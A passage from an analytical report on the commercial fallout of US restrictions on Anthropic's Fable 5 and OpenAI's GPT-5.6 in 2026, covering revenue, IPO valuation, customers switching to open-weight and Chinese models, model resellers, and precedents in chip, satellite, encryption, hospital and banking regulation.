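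Anthropic also listed the White House's framework for reviewing models as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position might avoid.

Neither Reuters nor Stanciuc reports a figure for sales lost during the suspension. The risk warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are weak evidence of harm, because companies list many risks that never materialise. The warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

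The revenue figures are more informative. Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) compares them with those of the second quarter. The first-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (The Next Web).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Fable 5 |
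|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.8 billion | – | Not yet released |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | About 144% | On sale for three days, then offline for the last 18 |
| July to September | $17 billion | About 47% | On sale throughout |

### Can anyone see the suspension in these figures?

Anthropic grew fastest in the quarter that contained almost the whole suspension. Before the suspension, it had forecast second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, and its actual revenue was about $700 million higher.

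Anthropic could still have lost a substantial amount. Its revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable 5 would have raised that by 10%, the company lost about $230 million over the 18 days, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. At 30%, the loss was about $690 million. Anthropic would still have beaten its forecast in either case. Its daily revenue was probably above the quarter's average by June, which would make both losses somewhat larger.

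Growth slowed in the third quarter, after Fable 5 had returned. Part of the slowdown could be a delayed effect of the suspension, since a customer who lost confidence in June might have signed a smaller contract in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists other explanations but not the suspension: customers' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of GPT-6 Astra, data-retention issues with Fable, and a claimed drop in customers' AI use during the third quarter.

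Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and contractual discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. With that money, its revenue would have grown by a little over 50%, still far below 144%. A company of Anthropic's size would also have found it very hard to more than double its revenue twice in a row. In dollars, the slowdown was much milder: revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

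### Forecasts before and after the suspension

FutureSearch, which makes a forecasting app, had predicted Anthropic's finances before the suspension and updated its predictions on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. For each quantity, it gave a median and a range that it thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| | Forecast before the suspension | Forecast on 18 June | Result by early December |
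|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion ($58–145 billion) | $93 billion ($58–149 billion) | Not yet known |
| Market value 90 days after the share sale | $1.05 trillion ($750 billion–1.6 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($627 billion–1.84 trillion) | Not known until February 2027 |
| Date of the share sale | 20 December 2026 (September 2026–May 2027) | 15 December 2026 (September 2026–April 2028) | 18 November 2026 |
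| Chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% | It took place |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it continued at its current pace. The $93 billion median is a prediction of Anthropic's pace in May 2027, which could differ a lot from its total revenue for that year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, so it would need to grow by another 37% to reach $93 billion.

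FutureSearch left the revenue forecast unchanged because it thought the order had little effect on Anthropic's main business. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant and fastest-growing product, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which stayed online. FutureSearch raised its median forecast of Claude Code's annual revenue from $20 billion to $21 billion because more businesses were adopting it.

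FutureSearch mainly changed its estimate of the worst outcomes. It had seen a 10% chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $750 billion 90 days after listing, and it lowered that threshold to $627 billion. It reasoned that an unresolved order would make investors pay less, and that regulators might ask more questions about the prospectus and delay the sale. The median valuation rose because SpaceX had just gone public at $1.77 trillion, which suggested that investors would pay more for large AI companies.

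After the Commerce Department lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low end to about $720 billion, recovering three-quarters of the fall. It expected some of the damage to last because investors now knew that officials could switch off Anthropic's best model. These are one forecaster's judgements, and nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without the order. Still, they suggest looking for a cost in a provider's share price, which may fall under the threat of another shutdown even if revenue hardly changes.

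### What investors paid in November

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced its shares at $83 each. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had expected a price between $70 and $78, and it increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares. The sale raised $81 billion, of which about $79 billion went to Anthropic before fees and the rest to existing shareholders.

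The valuation was 38% above FutureSearch's June median but well within its range. The two figures are not quite comparable because FutureSearch was predicting the market value 90 days later. The sale came about four weeks before the median date, so the long delay FutureSearch had feared did not happen.

Investors bought the shares after Anthropic warned them that the controls could return. The risk evidently did not deter them, although they might have paid more without it. Will Hobbs, an investment manager at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Among other things, he mentioned uncertainty about the size of the market and about how well AI companies can hold off competitors, but he did not mention export controls.

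If fear of another order lowered Anthropic's valuation by even 1%, shareholders lost $15 billion, which is more than the sales lost in June and more than the company's entire second-quarter revenue. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be difficult to measure because there is no similar company without that risk to compare Anthropic with.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Officials also tried another way to keep customers away from Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, during the dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar defence contractors, and the firms that work with them, from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it normally uses for companies from hostile countries.

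Anthropic sued on 9 March, telling the court that the government's actions had put its contracts with private firms "in doubt" and could be "jeopardizing hundreds of millions of dollars in the near-term", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). For scale, $500 million would have been about a tenth of the company's revenue for that quarter. Anthropic was describing money at risk, and it had a reason to make the danger sound serious. It also gained some business from the dispute, because consumers rushed to use Claude to show support.

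Anthropic lost work from the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, although it gave no dollar amount. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The courts have disagreed about the label. Anthropic largely won in the California district court in August, then lost its separate challenge in the Washington appeals court in September. By the time it published its prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Nolan.

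The label discourages government agencies and contractors from buying any of Anthropic's models, whereas customer approval restricts who can buy a particular model. A business with no government work could still buy Claude without permission.

| | GPT-5.6 preview | Suspension of Fable 5 | Pentagon label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost access or was told to stop buying | Everyone except about 20 organisations | All customers | Federal agencies, defence contractors and their partners |
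| What they could not use | One new series of models | Anthropic's newest general-purpose model | Any Anthropic model |
| Duration | 13 days | 19 days | Since early March, and still in dispute in late October |
| Provider's estimate of the cost | None known | None in press accounts of the prospectus | "Hundreds of millions of dollars" at risk |

The dispute over the label continued through the second and third quarters, so Anthropic's revenue for those months reflects any effect of the label as well as the suspension. A researcher with Anthropic's daily sales records might be able to separate the two. The label would be the more likely cause if defence contractors cut their spending from March onwards while other businesses did not. The suspension would be more likely if sales to every kind of customer grew more slowly between 13 and 30 June and recovered in July.

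## Do customers move to open-weight, foreign or unofficial models?

Some customers probably switched models while Fable 5 was offline, but no public data shows how many did so because of the ban. Chinese open-weight models gained users quickly in June 2026, but they had been gaining for months, mainly because they were cheap, and a strong new one came out within days of the ban. Most American businesses that tried such models kept paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

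### When is it worth switching?

A customer that loses access to a model will first look at the other models on sale. On 12 June those included Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so an open-weight model had to compete with those two rather than with Fable 5.

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), came close to Opus 4.8 on some tests. Zhao, in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, reports that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a programming test, against 75.1 for Opus 4.8 and 72.6 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Marathon, a harder test, it scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26. A team could have switched to GLM-5.2 for routine programming and lost little, but it would have noticed the difference on the hardest jobs.

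GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, costing about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). But a low price per token can be misleading, because some models use more tokens to do the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the ban, puts GLM-5.2's typical use at about 42,000 tokens, Opus 4.8's at 41,000 and GPT-5.5's at 16,000. If GLM-5.2 cost a sixth as much as GPT-5.5 per token, it would still cost about 44% as much per task.

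The expected length of the block matters because switching has a one-off cost: a firm has to rewrite its instructions to the model and test the results. If this costs $20,000 and the firm would then earn $500 a day more with the substitute than with its provider's older model, it gains from switching only if the block lasts more than 40 days. An 18-day block would leave it $11,000 worse off. A small developer who can switch for $1,000 would break even after two days with the same daily gain. Nobody outside the negotiations knew on 12 June how long the controls would last, so a firm could sensibly have switched and regretted it later. If the substitute is also cheaper, the saving continues after the block ends, and the firm had a reason to switch even without a block.

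Customers who switch also risk officials restricting the substitute. Those who left Anthropic for OpenAI in mid-June found two weeks later that the government had limited OpenAI's next model too. Open-weight models carried less of this risk. The August framework excluded them, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated banning them over the summer and decided against it.

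### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well.

On 3 December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The original Fable 5 scored lower, so by this measure a customer who lost access to that June version today could download a better model.

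The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Fable 5 had scored at least that 177 days earlier. A business that cannot use Chinese models, for instance because its clients object, therefore has a substitute that lags by about six months instead of three.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January. The gap is wider for hacking ability, the main concern behind the US restrictions. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, is at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Customers who are refused a model like Mythos 5 therefore have the weakest substitutes, although results vary by task. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 did better than Anthropic's Claude Code at finding vulnerabilities in a test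 by the security company Semgrep.

An overall score can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular customer. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader, at 60% of the price. But on an expert-graded test of professional work, Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That gap would be a serious problem for a start-up whose software searches a law firm's whole archive of contracts.

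### What happened to usage in June?

The most detailed figures come from routers, services that let customers use many companies' models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on traffic through the router OpenRouter, reports that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last week of June, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

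That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's share was 19.1% the week before Fable 5's launch pushed it up. Total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion, so Anthropic handled roughly 23% more tokens at the end of June than before the launch. Shares also cannot show which customers moved where. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the US order did not affect, lost 4.3 points in the same two weeks, more than Anthropic did.

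The daily figures suggest that customers were responding more to the new model than to the ban. In the three days after the shutdown, Zhipu's older GLM-5.1 processed 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual 63 billion, although two of those days fell on a weekend. GLM-5.1's traffic jumped to 231 billion tokens on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 became available through an API, and most of that traffic soon moved to the new model. The launch of GLM-5.2 was already under way before the ban, so Zhipu did not rush it out in response. Zhipu had begun a preview for some subscribers about two days before it opened the model to all of them, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026).

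A Chinese developer's traffic can also grow quickly without a ban. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, after the US controls had ended. Moonshot's traffic on Vercel's router more than quadrupled that month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

Spending data differs from token counts because open-weight models are so cheap. Ramp, which provides company cards, tracks what American firms buy. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-buying businesses paid for platforms serving open-weight and Chinese models in June, and that 96.4% of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) reports that the share paying for these platforms was 6.1% in July and that first-time buyers were still choosing American companies.

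The largest swing was between the two American leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026), Slash, another card company, compared the 30 days to 24 June with roughly the previous three months. OpenAI's share of AI spending rose by about 31 percentage points between the two periods, and Anthropic's fell by about as much. Anthropic's share then recovered from 48% in June as a whole to 68% in July, according to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026).

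| Measure | Before | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens, Vercel | 11% (April) | 29% | 36% |
| Anthropic's share of spending, Vercel | 65% (May) | 61% | 65% |
| Businesses using platforms for open-weight and Chinese models, Ramp | 4.5% (January) | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Businesses paying Anthropic, Ramp | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Anthropic's share of card spending, Slash | About 86% (March to late May) | 48% | 68% |

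Slash's figures suggest that customers left Anthropic during the ban and came back afterwards, but the first comparison starts in late May, more than two weeks before the ban, and a few large bills can move the totals. Fable 5 was also too small a part of Anthropic's sales to explain a swing this large. In the month after its return, it made up only 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. If the ban caused much of the swing, it must have put customers off Anthropic as a company.

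*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's limits, and then rebounded. It doesn't establish where the missing revenue went. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 52% of businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic already used both, so another American model would have been the easiest choice for many firms.

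By July, Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's router had returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. This could be true even if all the original teams came back. For example, if 100 teams had used the model in June and all of them returned, 900 new teams would produce the same figure.

None of these sources isolates the effect of the ban. Doing so would require records of individual customers, so that those who used Fable 5 on 12 June could be compared with similar customers who had not. The GPT-5.6 preview is even harder to study because unapproved customers had never used the model, so they could not be observed leaving it. They seem to have adopted it readily once they could. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a quarter of the OpenAI tokens that Ramp's customers bought.

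### Do the restrictions help Chinese developers?

Several analysts expected customers to move. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a geopolitical risk firm's assessment, warned on 30 June that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. Orient Securities, a Chinese brokerage that Zhao cites, argued that customers would start to value dependable supply over top performance. Zhipu's share price rose after the ban. In Shen's *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said that investors had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

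A rising share price shows what investors expected, not what customers bought. Chinese models were also growing well before June:

- Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).
- Open models have grown sharply on OpenRouter since 2025, according to Tunguz, an investor. Among them, DeepSeek led early on, and two other Chinese families, MiniMax and Kimi, overtook it in late 2025 and early 2026.
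- DeepSeek had a breakout month among American firms in May, which The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026) links to its low prices.

The trend continued after the controls ended. Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. People who use routers are unusually willing to switch models, so the wider market has probably moved less. Besides price, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) mentions easier fine-tuning and more control over data, which would attract customers with or without a ban.

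The counterargument is that short restrictions on a few models leave most demand untouched. The research firm Forrester judged that Anthropic's direct losses were limited because Fable 5 had been on sale only briefly. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a Reuters quote from Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some work to GLM-5.2 and keeping the rest where it was.

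The June figures fit this second view better, but the view depends on restrictions being short and rare. A firm that would lose money by switching for 18 days could gain from switching if it expected such a block every year. Chinese developers, whose models are now close enough to the frontier to attract such firms, would benefit most abroad, where a US order aimed at foreigners could leave a customer with no American frontier model.

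### How did other governments respond?

Foreign leaders treated the ban as a warning about dependence on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed no one for it but said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Asianet Newsable. He wanted countries to build more of their own AI and use a wider range of suppliers. The European Union, which had gained access to Mythos earlier that month after weeks of talks, said the ban underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty".

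Indian commentators drew a similar lesson. In the policy newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy (2026) wrote that the US system made it less certain who would get frontier models and strengthened the debate over AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on another state.

These statements commit no money, so a government's purchase of computers or contract with a local developer would be stronger evidence, though still hard to link to the ban. Asianet Newsable describes the June statements as reviving an existing debate, so a budget passed later in the year might fund something a government already wanted. The best evidence would be a contract or budget document in which a government cited the ban as a reason, or a plan it enlarged soon after 12 June.

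Building a national model is slower than downloading a foreign one. A government could be running Chinese weights on its own machines within weeks, which would protect it from an American cut-off. But it would then depend on China for the next version, which may be why politicians talk about domestic models instead.

### What do unofficial resellers sell?

A refused customer could also try to buy access to the restricted model from someone who has it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models in countries where the developers do not sell it, such as China. The reseller uses, or claims to use, its own account with the developer, and does not reveal where it sends a customer's requests.

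The researchers began with the published code for papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow service. The researchers then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

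They then tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 in total. They used a method called fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24, or 46%, appeared to be a different model from the one the seller named. In tests on models whose identity the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged a correctly named model only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 correctly named models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

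In four of the eleven mismatches, the model appeared to be another company's, and in two of those a buyer of GPT-5 apparently got a small, free Chinese model. In three, it seemed to be an older or less capable model from the right company. In the other four, it seemed to be larger or newer than the one ordered, which is hard to explain as a way of cheating customers.

All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% when the researchers bought it from Google. The researchers could not establish why. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the results may not apply to the other 14.

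The study predates the US restrictions, and its users were mostly academics, many of them in places where the developers had long refused to sell. It therefore can't show that anyone refused access in June turned to a reseller. It does show that a reseller market develops when a block lasts for years, and that a downstream builder who relied on it could be selling its clients the wrong model.

The main difficulty for officials is that the provider sees only the reseller's account. If an approved company resold its access, the government would have cleared one customer but would know nothing about the many others using the model through it. OpenAI could have checked for unusual traffic from each of the roughly 20 organisations approved for the GPT-5.6 preview, but that is much harder with thousands of customers. Also, 11 of the 17 services ran on free software that makes reselling simple.

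Fraud by resellers unintentionally helps officials to some extent, because a hacker who pays for a restricted model may receive a weaker one. But officials could not rely on this. Thirteen of the 24 offers passed the fingerprint test, so some buyers probably got the model they paid for.

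## What did earlier approval regimes do to competition?

Older approval regimes mostly helped the firms that did not need approval. Export licensing helped foreign suppliers, and established firms gained when newcomers needed a license to enter the domestic market. Researchers still disagree about how large these effects were, and some found little harm or even a benefit. The closest guide to how an AI provider may treat its small customers is banking, where governments held banks responsible for what customers did with their accounts.

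### AI chips for China

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, the main market the chip was designed for. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the notice and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had buyers for. For the following quarter it expected to lose about $8 billion, or roughly 15%, of its sales.

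Licences did not bring those sales back. Officials began approving Chinese buyers in July 2025, yet Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia sold no H20 chips to China that quarter. H20 sales were only about $50 million the next quarter, according to VectorShift. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that sizable orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

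President Trump then allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "approved customers in China". This is the nearest precedent for approving the customers of an AI model, and the conditions were demanding. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the seller must certify that:

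- exports will not delay any order from an American customer;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The seller must also list remote users who are based in China, Russia or several other countries, or whose parent companies are. Officials therefore examine the buyer's customers as well as the buyer. When OpenAI and the government limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners, they did not say publicly whether officials would also review the partners' customers.

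Officials also asked for 15% of revenue from H20 sales, and Trump later imposed a 25% duty on H200 chips bound for China, which must pass through the United States for testing. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that both payments are illegal because the Export Control Reform Act bars any fee for considering a licence application. No AI provider is known to have paid for the approval of its API customers, but Commerce based its June order to Anthropic on the same Act.

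Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of H200 chips to China were still negligible in mid-July 2026, despite US licences. By then China was running its own approval system. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August and had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China.

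Chinese chipmakers grew quickly in the meantime. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 chips, roughly twice Huawei's gain.

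Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share differ widely. IDC put it at 34% but did not say which products it had counted, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein had forecast 8% for all of 2026. In an interview reported in June 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share before the controls at about 95%, a figure that suits his argument against them.

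US licensing was only one cause of the decline. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also names Beijing's promotion of local chips and its import approvals. The two governments' policies are hard to separate, because China had more reason to promote its own suppliers once Washington had shown it could cut off American supply.

Nvidia kept growing despite the controls. It reports revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia's chips still lead Chinese ones in training the most advanced models.

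An AI provider could recover from a short block more easily than Nvidia did. Fable 5's traffic on one large router returned to its earlier level within weeks, while Nvidia's Chinese sales stayed low after licences became available. The Chinese government wanted Nvidia's customers to buy elsewhere. An American start-up that is refused a model faces no such pressure, but a foreign customer might if its own government decides to back a local developer.

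API approval would also cover far more customers. BIS expected the H200 rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. Officials could examine that many buyers in detail, but not every business that uses a popular API.

### Satellites after 1999

Congress ordered the licensing of commercial satellite exports moved from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which took over on 15 March 1999. The State Department applied the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for weapons. American manufacturers then needed the department's approval to sell a satellite abroad, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign buyer.

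Within two years, the American share of the world satellite market had fallen from 75% to 45%, according to trade association figures in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). A study estimated that California's satellite manufacturers lost $1.2 billion and more than 1,000 jobs in 2000, mainly because of the controls (Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*).

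Other counts also show a decline in the American share, but they differ on its size and timing. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reported a fall from 83% to 50% (Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006)). The trade association later put the share in 2000 at 61%, not 45%, and the 2005 share at 41% (Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008)). Some of these figures probably count orders for one type of satellite and others count revenue from several types.

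The market was also small enough for a few contracts to change the result. TerraDaily reports that California's manufacturers won 13 orders for large communications satellites in 2000 and European companies won 16. That gave the Americans 45% of the 29 orders, and winning nine of the European companies' orders would have returned their share to about 75%.

All of these studies compare the years before 1999 with the years after, so they cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of anything else that changed. World revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Satellite Today (2000), and European manufacturers were improving. Better European satellites could explain why American companies lost share to Europeans, though a falling market alone would not.

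Buyers' behaviour provides more direct evidence. American firms told the CSIS researchers that foreign governments set bidding deadlines too short for anyone who needed US approval. Alcatel, a French company, advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, and its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The Space Review estimates, partly from talks with satellite executives, that US manufacturers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion, mainly because of the rules. According to CSIS, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2010 that "ITAR-free" marketing drew away scientists and engineers as well as customers.

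Downstream builders could lose business in the same way. If a law firm wants a contract-drafting tool by the end of the month, it may not wait for a start-up whose access is under review. It could also ask for a product that contains no restricted model, as satellite buyers asked for satellites with no American parts.

Most commercial satellites did not return to Commerce's control until 2014, and by then the damage may have been permanent. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce, told Satellite Today (2011) that the industry had lost market share and could not "get it all back magically".

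### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon for much of the 1990s. A company could sell it freely at home but needed a licence to export it, and officials usually approved mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days on borrowed computers.

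Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of the time, therefore offered a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everyone else. Officials made exceptions for some customers, notably banks. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follows a similar pattern, in that only approved organisations get the model with fewer safeguards.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) lists 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in late 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. Foreign customers who could not buy strong encryption from American companies because of export controls could evidently get it elsewhere.

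That survey counted products, not sales, so it cannot show how much business American companies lost. It also cannot show how many of the products would have existed without the controls. Netscape and Microsoft dominated the world browser market throughout the period, even though foreigners got the weaker versions. Customers may accept a restricted product if it is otherwise much better than the alternatives.

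The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, but many websites kept accepting the weak encryption keys introduced because of them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using these keys, a flaw they named FREAK.

Encryption is a good comparison for open-weight models, because anyone could copy the mathematics and write a new program. It is a poorer comparison for closed frontier models, because a small foreign company could build good encryption with a few skilled programmers but could not train a rival to Mythos 5 that way.

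### Permission to open a hospital

The export cases involve foreign rivals that US officials could not control. Certificate-of-need laws show the effects of approval within one country. In about 35 US states, a company that wants to open certain health facilities or buy some kinds of expensive equipment must first persuade the state that the area needs them. In many of these states, existing hospitals can object to a newcomer's application.

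Economists can compare states with and without certificate-of-need laws, and follow states that repealed them. *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found that states with these laws had 30% fewer hospitals per person. States that required a certificate for outpatient surgery centres had 14% fewer of those centres. The study tried to account for differences in population and income, but states that keep these laws may differ from the others in ways it did not account for.

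Certificate-of-need laws were supposed to save money by preventing hospitals from building more than patients needed. *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?* (Conover and Sloan, 1998) found that long-established programmes reduced acute care spending by about 5% per person but did not significantly reduce total health spending. Hospital profits were higher where the laws applied, which is consistent with approval protecting existing firms. Yet states that repealed their laws saw no surge in new facilities.

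Some results favour the laws. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002), in the medical journal *JAMA*, studied more than 900,000 older Americans who had heart bypass surgery. In states that had always required certificates, 4.4% died, compared with 5.1% in states without the requirement. Hospitals in the regulated states also did more of these operations, averaging 191 a year compared with 104, and surgical teams may improve with practice. DiSesa and colleagues (2006) later analysed a national surgery database and found no such difference in deaths after adjusting for patients' condition.

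New competitors are not always a clear gain either. After Pennsylvania ended its certificate requirement in 1996, more hospitals began to offer heart surgery. In *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) found that better surgeons then treated more patients, but judged that the costs of operating rooms and equipment for the new programs roughly cancelled out the benefits.

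The hospital studies support the argument that an approval requirement for AI can reduce the number of firms, even if officials mean to serve the public. They are less useful for estimating the size of the effect. It could be smaller for AI because a start-up refused a frontier model can still enter the market with an older one, while a certificate applicant needs approval to enter at all. But it could also be larger, because hospitals usually know the criteria and can appeal, and applicants for early access to AI models in 2026 could do neither.

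### Why banks dropped customers

Anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to check who its customers are, watch their transactions and report anything suspicious, but no official approves each customer. A bank that misses a criminal may have to pay a large fine. HSBC, a British bank, agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in 2012 after US authorities found that drug cartels had moved money through it.

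Many banks responded by closing accounts or refusing whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. The US Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Bank Secrecy Act*, surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. An estimated 80% had also limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer attention from regulators.

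These figures combine closures of criminals' accounts, which the rules are meant to cause, with closures that hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) gives a better idea of who those customers were. It lists small and medium-sized money-transfer businesses, charities that work in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that send few payments. The Treasury concluded that banks dropped customers mainly because checking them cost too much relative to the revenue they brought in.

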